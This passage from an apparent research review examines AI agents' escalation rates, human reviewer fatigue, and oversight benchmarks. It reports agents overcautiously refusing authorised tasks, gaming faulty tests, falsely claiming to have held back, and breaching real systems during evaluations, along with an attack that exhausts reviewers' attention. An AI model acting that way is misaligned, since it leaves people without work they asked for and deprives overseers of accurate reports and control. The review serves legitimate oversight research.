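The evidence on how people oversee agents is mostly self-reported. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers. Some treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The interviews show how oversight can go wrong, but not how often it does or whether the developers used to be better at it, so the training loop is still a hypothesis.

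Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that tests the same people's ability to catch an agent's errors before and after months of supervising it. Anthropic's trial does not show whether people lose this skill over months, because a decline within one session is a lapse of attention, which may go away after a night's sleep. Dissanayake and colleagues found no relation between people's experience with agents and their success at finding defects, but with only 36 participants, this is weak evidence against a loss of skill.

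The paper proposes six kinds of remedy.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Better-designed decisions | The agent presents a finished batch of related actions for review |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The employer tracks review times and rates of disagreement, or plants known errors |
| Training | Reviewers regularly do the work without AI |
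| Scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Job design | Reviewers have no stake in approval and no output target that discourages scrutiny |

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may work towards the measure instead of the goal behind it. For example, a reviewer whose employer tracks review times can leave the window open while doing something else. A missed planted error is unambiguous, but a falling rate of disagreement can have more than one explanation, as the data from Yu and colleagues illustrate.

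Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The improvement in Dissanayake and colleagues' second round suggests that people may adapt quickly if they learn what they missed, but in ordinary work they often never find out.

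Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools can help, but doubt that tools alone will solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives some support for that doubt. In its final study, 12 employees of a technology company checked a web agent's work. A better display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate.

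### What a steady approval rate can hide

The fall in the detection rate from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial would barely change the approval rate. If 1% of prompts propose a dangerous command and users reject 3% of the harmless ones in both cases, they approve 96.86% of all prompts at a detection rate of 17% and 96.98% at 5%. Both figures round to the 97% that Anthropic reports for Claude Code's users, but the number of dangerous commands stopped falls from 170 to 50 in every 1,000.

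Tired users would probably reject fewer harmless commands too, so the approval rate might rise noticeably, just as it would if the agent improved. If the agent got worse while its users became less attentive, the two effects on the rate could cancel out.

Collecting more data is impractical. Even if nothing else changed, an operator would need more than 300,000 prompts from before detection fell, and as many from after, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 96.86% from 96.98%. With about 100 planted commands in each period, the operator would have the same chance of noticing that detection had dropped from 17% to 5%.

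## Experiments on whether agents stop themselves when they should

An agent that escalates the right decisions to people leaves them fewer errors to catch. Precision and recall measure how well it chooses what to escalate. Precision is the share of its escalations that were needed. Recall, which is the agent's own detection rate, is the share of needed escalations that it made.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 tasks need a person's decision, and two agents each escalate 100 tasks.

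| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Needed escalations | 80 | 20 |
| Needless escalations | 20 | 80 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 80 |
| Precision | 80% | 20% |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |

Both agents have an escalation rate of 10%, but the first misses 20 cases and the second misses 80. An agent that picked 100 tasks at random would get about 10 right, so the second agent is not much better than chance. In general,

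escalation rate = share of tasks that need a person × recall ÷ precision

so the rate stays the same if precision and recall fall by the same factor. A manager can estimate precision from the 100 escalated tasks, but recall also depends on the other 900, so researchers decide in advance which tasks need a person.

### Asking or guessing

One way to create such tasks is to withhold information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used 300 database and programming tasks with three to five gaps in each. One database task asked for a count of quick pit stops without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a missing fact only if the question targeted it. Here, precision is the share of questions that targeted a gap, and recall is the share of gaps the agent resolved. A task counted as solved if at least one of three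 attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
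| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The models could do most of these tasks but usually guessed when they should have asked. Counting questions can also be misleading. Assuming each useful question resolved one gap, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about four questions per database task and five per programming task. By that count it would seem slightly more careful on the programming tasks, but it resolved far fewer of the gaps there.

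Claude did not always ask a question when it noticed a problem. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Asking everything at the start would not have worked, because many gaps only became apparent during the work. When Claude could not inspect the database, its recall on those tasks fell from 61% to 11%.

Every task in HiL-Bench had gaps, so the results don't show how often an agent would ask needless questions when its instructions were complete. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) included some tasks in which agents could infer the missing information, and found that GPT-5.2 asked too much and the Gemini models too little. On one set of tasks, removing two pieces of information cut GPT-5.2's success from 100% to 40%, and letting it ask questions raised that to 77%. Two later GPT models, by contrast, asked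 far too little in HiL-Bench, possibly because the tasks and the software around the models differed.

A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses. It used seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with something missing or ambiguous, for a total of 20,160 runs. The rate at which agents asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models. A company that switches harnesses could therefore see this rate change even if it keeps the same model.

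AM-Bench also tested unclear or missing goals separately from unclear or missing rules. When the goal was unclear or missing, the share of tasks completed fell by 57 percentage points. When a rule was unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the rules fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have let them finish some of the incomplete tasks but would not have prevented most of the rule violations. An agent that doesn't know a rule can keep working, so it has less reason to ask than an agent stuck without a clear goal. Some of the violations are excusable, because half of the task versions with an unclear or missing rule left the rule out altogether.

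### Refusing harmful tasks and completing harmless ones

An agent can avoid every harmful action by refusing everything, so a fair test also needs harmless tasks that look risky. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 sets of four related tasks. Each set had an ordinary task, an openly harmful one, one that looked risky but was authorised, and one that looked routine but required an unauthorised action. The table shows six of the 17 systems they tested.

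| System | Safe on routine-looking unauthorised tasks | Completed risky-looking authorised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 in the OpenClaw harness | 99.5% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% | 40.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.6% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 66.4% | 90.2% |

Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 on unauthorised tasks and completed twice as many authorised ones, so an agent can be cautious about unauthorised tasks without leaving as many authorised ones unfinished as GPT-5.5 did.

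Agents may have failed at some of the uncompleted tasks rather than refused them. To measure how much agents would gain from better judgement, Yang and colleagues trained a small model to correct an agent's reasoning just before each action. With this add-on, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the risky-looking authorised tasks and remained 99.5% safe on the unauthorised ones. It could evidently do at least twice as many of the authorised tasks as it had completed on its own, and needless caution is the most likely reason it hadn't done them. Across ten systems, the add-on raised completion by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safety on the unauthorised tasks by 5.4 points.

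A fall in refusals after such a change would be mostly good news. However, GPT-5.5's safety across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5% with the add-on. Its safety on the routine-looking unauthorised tasks did not change, so it must have become less safe on some of the others.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested restraint more broadly, using 263 pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, such as a missing tool or a contradiction in the instructions. The agent should complete one task in each pair, and refuse or ask a question in the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for first place among 17 models, getting both tasks right in about 59% of pairs. Gemini was right on more of the tasks it should have completed (90.5%, compared with 76.5% for Claude), but on fewer of those it should have stopped on (65.4%, compared with 79.0%).

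Across all the models, the tasks on which the agent should have stopped ended in four ways:

- In 59.9% of runs, the agent held back and said so.
- In 17.8%, it held back but did not tell the user.
- In 19.7%, it carried on as if nothing were wrong.
- In 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed to have held back.

Counting the agent's own reports would miss the silent stops and include the false reports, which made up about 4% of all reported stops. Some of these agents had cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

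The agents were not more careful when the stakes were higher. They refused or asked in 63% of runs where the task involved changing something and in 62% of runs where it only required information. When the problem emerged during the work, 74% of failures to stop came after the agent had seen the evidence.

### Confidence and success

An operator could tell an agent to escalate whenever it has low confidence. This only helps if the agent is less confident on the runs that will fail.

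*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge if their own code works, using 100 programming tasks. After each run, a second copy of the same model reviewed the proposed code and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of its solutions worked. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Reviewers rated a successful run higher than a failed one only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

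Claude's doubts during a run were no more useful. Its average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, but it fell slightly more on runs that succeeded than on runs that failed. A rule to escalate when confidence dropped below 50% would have produced many late escalations with little relation to whether the agent needed help.

Asking the reviewers to look for bugs made them less overconfident. They gave at least a 70% chance of success to 45% of failed runs, down from 72%. However, GPT's confidence fell almost equally on good and bad solutions, so the new prompt would have increased escalations without improving the choice of what to escalate. Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell more on bad solutions, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

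*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a method that estimates a run's chance of success without asking the model. It takes the probability that the model assigned to each token, or piece of text, as it wrote, and condenses these probabilities into 48 features of the whole run. The features include how confidence changed from step to step, how unstable it was within a step, and its level at the beginning and end. A simple statistical model, fitted to past runs with known outcomes, then turns the features into the estimate.

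The table compares agents' stated confidence with the best version of the new method on three sets of questions. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the success rate. The ranking score is the chance that a successful run gets higher confidence than a failed one.

| Questions | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, new method | Ranking, stated | Ranking, new method |
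|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 12% | 7% | 66% | 75% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 45% | 10% | 59% | 71% |
| HLE (very hard, many subjects) | 66% | 3% | 61% | 64% |

On HLE, the calibration error almost disappears but the ranking barely improves. A method can achieve this by learning that most runs fail, without learning which ones. Ranking matters more for escalation, because a person can check only some of the runs and needs to see those most likely to have failed. The gains on the other two sets are more useful. But most of the paper's eight benchmarks consist of questions with a correct answer, so the results are little evidence of whether the method would flag an agent that was about to delete the wrong files. The method also requires token probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues had to choose models that provide them.

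### A channel for raising concerns

Sometimes an agent can't complete a task honestly because the task is broken. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents given impossible tasks looked for workarounds instead of reporting that the tasks were impossible. They eventually broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform.

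Gomez tested whether a reporting tool would reduce cheating on nine programming problems with faulty tests. An agent could cheat by editing the tests or by writing in the expected answers. Some agents had a tool for reporting a problem to an independent authority, some had a written policy against cheating, some had both and some had neither. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition, for 360 runs per condition.

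| Condition | Runs with cheating | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | No tool |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Policy | 9.7% | No tool |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% |

Adding the policy to the tool raised the rate of reports and cut cheating by about two-thirds. The agents solved about as many problems with both measures (52.5%) as with neither (50.6%), so they were not just giving up. Only two of the 154 reports came from runs in which the agent also cheated.

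All nine problems had a real defect, so recall was only 26% even with both measures. Some defects were hard to discover, but the agents often did not report problems they had noticed. Across all five conditions, including one with a one-line warning against cheating, the agents raised concerns about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of runs, but mentioned them in the submitted answer in only 12%.

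Precision looks almost perfect, since 153 of the 154 reports named the actual defect. But Gomez never gave the reporting tool to agents working on problems with sound tests, so the experiment could not measure how often they would raise false alarms. The instructions also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so some of the benefit may have come from that advice rather than from the tool.

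The effect varied greatly between models. With both measures, only two of the eight models cheated, both of them Gemini models. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often with the reporting tool alone than with neither measure.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), an earlier experiment, found a similar split. It gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so agents could pass only by cheating. When agents could flag a task for a person, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The option also slightly lowered performance on ordinary tasks, which suggests that agents sometimes flagged tasks they could have completed.

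### New models, prompts and training

A model update can change the escalation rate even if the work stays the same. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, along with a hint and a figure for how often the hint was right. Each model made a prediction, then chose to act on it or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its decisions, with a higher figure meaning a more cautious model. The figure varied widely within model families, from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to 91% for GPT-5-nano, and from 56% for a small Qwen model to 81% for a much larger one. A bank that moved from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would probably see escalations fall sharply on the same loan applications.

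Upgrading a model can also increase refusals. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest flagship model, sometimes mistook its own working files for untrusted code that needed a malware check and refused to edit them. The researchers added a note to every agent's instructions saying that the files were its own. An operator who upgraded to this model without such a note might have seen a jump in refusals unrelated to danger.

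Even small changes in a prompt's wording can matter. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on over 85% of one set of impossible tasks when the prompt told it to implement the specification without modifying the tests. When the prompt also told it to stop and explain any flawed test, it cheated on 1%. With the same added instruction, o3 still cheated on 33%.

Prompts work better on some models than on others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, so a model should escalate when its accuracy is below 75%. This raised the share of correct choices from 65% to 76% for GPT-5-mini, but only from 62% to 64% for the small Qwen model. Adding more reasoning raised the shares to 87% and 79%, respectively. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models only prompted to clarify either did so on every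 query or asked questions too vague to help.

Training can have a larger effect. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the small Qwen model on worked examples of the cost calculation, it made the right choice almost every time, including on a kind of decision it had not seen in training. But the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure. Without it, the model was right about 84% of the time.

Trinh and colleagues trained a model to find the gaps for itself. It earned 0.3 points for a question that targeted a gap, lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final bonus based on the share of gaps it found. Both precision and recall improved, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. Developers could also do the opposite and reward agents for escalating less.

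### From test tasks to real work

The biggest unknown is how often deployed agents need a person. Suppose an agent escalates 60% of the tasks that need a person and 5% of those it could handle alone. If half of all tasks need a person, as in a test with matched pairs, its precision (the share of its escalations that are necessary) is 92%. If only 2% of tasks need a person, precision falls to 20%, even though the agent behaves the same way. Good precision in an experiment therefore doesn't guarantee that users will find an agent's questions worthwhile.

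The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench always replied, knew the missing facts and never got annoyed, whereas a real user may be away, give a wrong answer or tell the agent to stop asking. Claude Code asks its users more questions on complex tasks, but usage data do not show how many of those questions were necessary or how many necessary ones it never asked.

Agents may also behave differently in tests than in real work. Gomez cites an Anthropic review which found that Claude models had compromised real systems during cybersecurity evaluations after explaining away signs that their targets were real. An agent that mistakes a real system for a test may not stop when it should. It may also stop more readily when it recognises a test than it would in real work, in which case experiments would overestimate recall.

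## Models and proposals for the right rate

Even if operators knew how often an agent needs a person, they would still have to decide how often to involve one. Some researchers see every human intervention as a drawback and want as few as possible. Writers on lean production want workers to call for help with even the smallest problem. Others want to keep the escalation rate within a range because they think very high and very low rates are both dangerous. Much of the disagreement is about how much is lost when work stops and how well the person who responds handles the problem.

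### Fewer interventions

One way to score an agent is to count interventions against it, since people use agents to avoid doing the work themselves. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (2025) does this with an "Autonomy Index", which is 1 minus the number of interventions per step. If people intervene in 5 steps of a 50-step financial audit, the index is 90%. An agent that nobody watches would score 100%. The paper also measures how many tasks the agent completes. This would reveal an agent that fails without help, but not one that completes a task by breaking a rule. The index also gives no credit for interventions that save a task. *HAS-Bench* measures these separately, as the share of tasks that an agent fails alone but that succeed when a person takes part.

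*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) makes a stronger case for fewer interventions because it fixes the safety rules first. Its agents follow an explicit security policy, and a person has to approve only the actions that don't comply with it. An agent can't reduce interventions by being less careful, so it has to find a way to do the task with fewer exceptions to the policy.

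The paper counts the interventions on completed tasks and measures the share of tasks completed with at most k interventions. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 60 alone, 20 with one approval and 5 with two. It needed 30 interventions, and its completion rate is 60% for k = 0, 80% for k = 1 and 85% for k = 2. An agent that completed 80 tasks alone under the same policy would be better, provided the policy covers the real dangers.

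*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes calculating the right escalation rate from a quality requirement instead of choosing it in advance. The organisation sets the requirement, and experts evaluate some of the agent's work. The method then looks for the rule that automates the most tasks while meeting the requirement. With enough evaluations, it finds the highest safe automation rate that any of the candidate rules can reach. If no rule meets the requirement, the organisation can escalate every task.

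That guarantee depends on escalation being safe. In Yan's experiment, people approved 46% of the excessive actions that a model escalated to them.

### More calls for help

Lean writers defend Toyota's rule that no problem is too small to justify a call for help. Miller, writing for the lean training company Gemba Academy, applies the rule even to minor flaws and near misses.

An andon call also provides information. According to an article from the Lean Enterprise Institute, problems stay unnoticed without an andon system, and the calls help a team choose which issues the maintenance staff should work on. Maintenance can then tell the engineers what really needs fixing. If a badly placed parts bin slows a worker by two seconds per car and a team leader spends ten minutes moving it, the factory recovers the time after 300 cars, which is well under a day's output at a plant like Georgetown.

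This argument holds only if someone answers the call, as the failed andon systems showed, and then removes the cause. A developer who approves the same harmless command for the fiftieth time learns nothing new. If she changes the settings so the agent no longer asks about that command, the earlier prompts have been useful, but the number of prompts should then fall.

### When stopping the line pays

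Several researchers have calculated when a line stop is worth the lost production. Shin and Min's *An analysis of line‐stop strategy in just‐in‐time manufacturing* (1995) compared stopping the line to fix each defect with scrapping defective products or sending them to a separate repair station. In its computational experiments, stopping the line saved more money.

In *Analysis of Andon Type Transfer Production Lines*, Li and Blumenfeld (2005) studied output instead of cost. They derived formulas for the number of good parts made by a transfer line, a row of machines that each part passes through in turn. They found that using andon to stop the line and fix problems is the better way to produce many good parts when repairs are short. The result assumes that a stop lets workers solve the problem and that the goal is to make as many good parts as possible. It does not account for the harm a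 defective part might do to a customer.

A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why repair time matters. Suppose a line makes one part a minute and a fraction d of the parts are defective. Without stops, it makes 1 − d good parts a minute. If it stops for T minutes to fix each defect, every part is good but takes 1 + dT minutes on average. Stopping produces more good parts if

1/(1 + dT) > 1 − d, or equivalently T < 1/(1 − d)

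If 5% of parts are defective, the line makes 57 good parts an hour without stopping. If it stops to repair each defect, it makes 58.5 when a repair takes 30 seconds and 52 when a repair takes three minutes. Stopping breaks even when a repair takes 1.05 minutes, slightly longer than it takes to make one part. This assumes that workers notice every defect and never stop the line for a good part, and that fixing one defect doesn't prevent later ones.

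The last assumption is often wrong. Kim's MIT doctoral thesis, *Integrated Quality and Quantity Modelling of a Production Line* (2005), distinguishes persistent faults from random ones. A persistent fault, such as a broken thread in a loom, spoils all output until someone repairs it, so the machine should stop at once. If defects are random and independent, the next part is no more likely to be bad than any other, so stopping the machine loses working time without improving quality.

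Most machines have both kinds of defect, and one bad part isn't enough to tell which kind it is. Kim modelled two machines with a buffer between them. Each machine made 99.7% good parts when in good condition, but sometimes went out of adjustment and then made only bad ones. Kim compared stopping a machine after one defect with waiting for two in a row. By Kim's formulas, the one-defect rule stops a healthy machine about once every 333 parts, and the two-defect rule about once every 111,000. Under the two-defect rule, a machine makes one extra bad part each time it goes out of adjustment.

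When Kim varied the share of good parts from a healthy machine, the one-defect rule gave the higher output of good parts only if that share was at least about 99.7%. Quick repairs and frequent persistent faults also favoured the rule. Kim concluded that Toyota's practice of stopping at the first defect was probably close to optimal for its plants, where more than 99.99% of parts are good. The model assumes perfect inspection, and unreliable inspection would weaken the case for the rule. It also leaves out what workers learn from a stop, which is the main benefit that lean writers claim.

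For an agent, the equivalent question is whether one bad action makes the next more likely. An agent that has misread its instructions may keep building on the mistake, whereas a mistyped file name may be an isolated error. Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row, a rule much like Kim's two-defect rule.

### A target band

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design for controlling what a company's agents may do. One layer, or "plane", decides whether an action may go ahead, and the other four (network, identity, endpoint and data) enforce the decision. Besides allowing or denying an action, the system can pause, change, postpone or reverse it, reduce the agent's permissions, or escalate to a person.

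Tallam defines the escalation rate as the share of actions the system sends for human approval, and would judge it against a target band instead of minimising it. A rate that is too low lets consequential actions go ahead without review, while one that is too high makes the agent "an approval-generating machine that exhausts human attention". Tallam gives no figures for the band, because the best rate depends on a company's policies and the threats it faces. The published tests cover the speed and correctness of the software's core, so they are not evidence that keeping to a band makes agents safer.

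Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. It recommends stronger checks where the stakes are high, the action is hard to reverse or the agent has more freedom. This is a good reason to set a separate target range for the escalation rate of each type of action. Escalating 5% of actions might be excessive for an agent that drafts web pages and far too little for one that transfers money.

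Tallam's design also ties approval to an action's effect rather than its name. If a company requires approval for refunds over a certain amount, an agent could avoid the rule by issuing several small credits, so Tallam would require approval for any action that gives a customer something of value. Without such a rule, the agent could pay out large sums unreviewed while the escalation rate stayed within its band.

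### What the reviewers can handle

One way to set the upper edge of a band is to ask how many escalations the staff can answer in time. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, uses a standard model of queues for this. If λ escalations arrive per hour and each of c reviewers can handle μ per hour, then

average wait = P ÷ (cμ − λ)

where P is the probability that all the reviewers are busy when an escalation arrives. For a single reviewer, P is λ/μ. The table shows the average waits if each decision takes five minutes on average, so that μ = 12.

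| Reviewers | Escalations per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 minutes |
| 1 | 8 | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 11 | 55 minutes |
| 2 | 16 | 4 minutes |

The wait for review grows steeply as the reviewer approaches full capacity. Two reviewers who share a queue keep waits shorter than two with separate queues, because neither sits idle while escalations wait for the other.

Besanson compares the average wait with the time in which the organisation can still undo the action cheaply. If the wait is longer, the organisation should hire more reviewers, change what it escalates or block the action outright. In Besanson's example, the system holds any purchase order of at least €50,000 for up to ten minutes and denies it if nobody has decided by then. If decisions take five minutes, one reviewer could handle at most eight such orders an hour before the average wait exceeded ten minutes. Even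 at eight an hour, about a third of the orders would wait longer than ten minutes, so a sensible limit would be lower.

The lowest acceptable escalation rate depends on how many actions need a person's decision. Suppose a company's agents propose 200 actions an hour, 2% of which need one, and the company wants the agents to escalate at least 90% of those. The escalation rate must then be at least 1.8%, even with no needless escalations. If the company has one reviewer who can handle eight escalations an hour, the upper limit is 4%. A rate outside this range would show that something was wrong, but agents with a rate inside it could still be escalating the wrong actions. The company would also need a separate study to arrive at the 2% figure.

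The queue model assumes that escalations arrive independently. If one bad instruction causes 20 agents to ask for help at once, the wait will be much longer than the formula predicts.

### A reviewer who tires

Besanson's formula covers how long people take to decide, but not how well. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable with each additional review. A guard gives every proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those that reach a threshold, so a lower threshold means more escalations. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

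r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. After that, each review lowers their reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. With C = 25, reliability is 100% at the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through if the guard allows it, or if the guard escalates it to a reviewer who is too tired to notice the danger. With a higher escalation rate, the guard allows fewer dangerous actions but tired reviewers miss more of them. Turan simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent and looked for the rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

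| Capacity C | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything was less safe than escalating about two-thirds of the actions. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has an average reliability of 48.5% when seeing all 125 actions and 64.5% when seeing only 80.

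Fewer escalations help only if the guard is good at choosing which actions to escalate. Turan's formula can show this for two hypothetical guards that each escalate 80 of the 125 actions. The table assumes that the 83 dangerous actions are spread evenly through the sequence and that C is 25.

| Policy | Dangerous actions escalated | Caught by the reviewer | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 83 | 40 | 52% |
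| Escalate 80, chosen perfectly | 80 | 52 | 38% |
| Escalate 80, chosen at random | 53 | 34 | 59% |

With the random guard, cutting the number of escalations makes things worse, because the reviewer never sees 30 of the dangerous actions. An operator who lowers the escalation rate to spare the reviewers therefore needs to know how well the guard ranks risks. (Turan's own figure for escalating everything is 57%, not 52%, presumably because more of the dangerous actions came late in the sequence.)

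Turan assumed the model's fatigue formula rather than measuring fatigue, and the finding that the safest rate is below 100% follows from that formula. The formula doesn't account for rest, so a reviewer who took a break after 25 actions would be as tired at the 26th as one who hadn't. Reviewers in the model also start out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers rejected only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

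The data are also too limited to support 64% as a general target. All the results come from the same 125 actions, which Turan labelled by hand and weighted towards hard cases. By those labels, two-thirds were dangerous, so a high escalation rate was bound to score well. In OpenAI's example of ordinary use, only 7% of actions reached the guard. Turan also counted as dangerous 52 actions that only needed approval, some of which a careful reviewer might well have allowed.

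Other people might have labelled the actions differently. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one considered 45 of the 125 actions safe, which left 64% needing a person's attention. The pragmatic one considered 87 safe, which left only 30%. Two companies with the same agent, guard and reviewers could therefore have good reason to choose very different rates.

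Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones to tire the reviewer. With a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. With a guard that escalated 26%, the attack did not work until there were about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 its chance of success was around 80%, as high as with the stricter guard. The simulation relies on the same assumption about fatigue, but it illustrates a real disadvantage of escalating routine actions, since anyone who can make an agent busy can also use up its reviewer's attention.

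The idea that a machine should take account of the person it defers to predates today's agents. In research on "learning to defer", a model learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to an expert. Turan notes that most of this work assumes the expert's reliability never changes. The FALCON system instead models experts' fatigue with curves based on psychology. The DeCCaF system keeps each expert's error rate fixed but limits how many cases each can take and gives more weight to more serious mistakes. Turan credits these systems with the main ideas and claims only to have applied and measured them for agents' actions.

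### What official guidance requires

The main official rules and guidance on human oversight address which decisions need a person and what that person must be able to do, but they do not set an escalation or interruption rate.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. An overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 72 requires providers to monitor how their high-risk systems perform after they go on the market. A company could include escalation counts in that monitoring, and Besanson proposes logging every escalation for this purpose. Neither article specifies how many escalations there should be. In Besanson's purchasing example, the company chooses the €50,000 threshold and ten-minute limit, which the law does not require.

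The EU AI Act comes closest to setting a rate in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so humans review 100% of those decisions. The number of reviews depends on how many matches the system makes.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework asks organisations to define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval. It lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user as reasons for a checkpoint. An agent that rarely meets any of these conditions could have a very low escalation rate and still follow the guidance.

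Lassiter and Bent reproduce the OECD's scale of autonomy. At one level, the agent acts only if a person approves. At a higher level, it acts unless a person steps in, and at the highest, no person is involved. The rate of approval requests is 100% by design at the first of these levels and zero at the last. The scale includes no recommended rate for any of them.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report that the Australian government commissioned but has not adopted as policy, comes closer to proposing a target. It recommends that each organisation set a maximum sustainable workload per reviewer for each level of risk. The organisation should track the escalation rate alongside the age of the approval queue, the time reviewers spend on each case, how often they override the agent and how many planted errors they catch. If the workload exceeds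 the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

The report describes a test that could help find the limit, though it gives no number for it. An organisation gives reviewers known errors under their normal workload and compares the share they catch with the share people catch when they have enough time and resources. Repeating the test at several workloads would show how quickly reliability falls as workload rises in that organisation, and those measurements would replace the curve that Turan had to assume.

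## How the rate can move while safety does not

Once a company sets a target for its escalation rate and judges people by it, they have a reason to change the rate in whatever way is easiest. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target usually stops being a good measure.

The signal rate, r = p·s + (1 − p)·f, can fall because p falls, meaning there are fewer real problems, as people hope. But it also moves when the detection rate s or the false-alarm rate f changes, or when someone changes which events count. Some of these changes happen even when nobody has set a target for the rate.

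### Unreported injuries on the railway

Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, had to report two main kinds of workplace injury to its regulator. "Major" injuries were typically broken bones, amputations or anything that put someone in hospital for more than a day. "Lost-time" injuries kept someone from their normal work for more than three days in a row. Between 2005/06 and 2009/10, lost-time injuries in the company's internal safety reports fell from 301 a year to 102. Directors credited better protective equipment and working practices, and the motivating effect of safety league tables.

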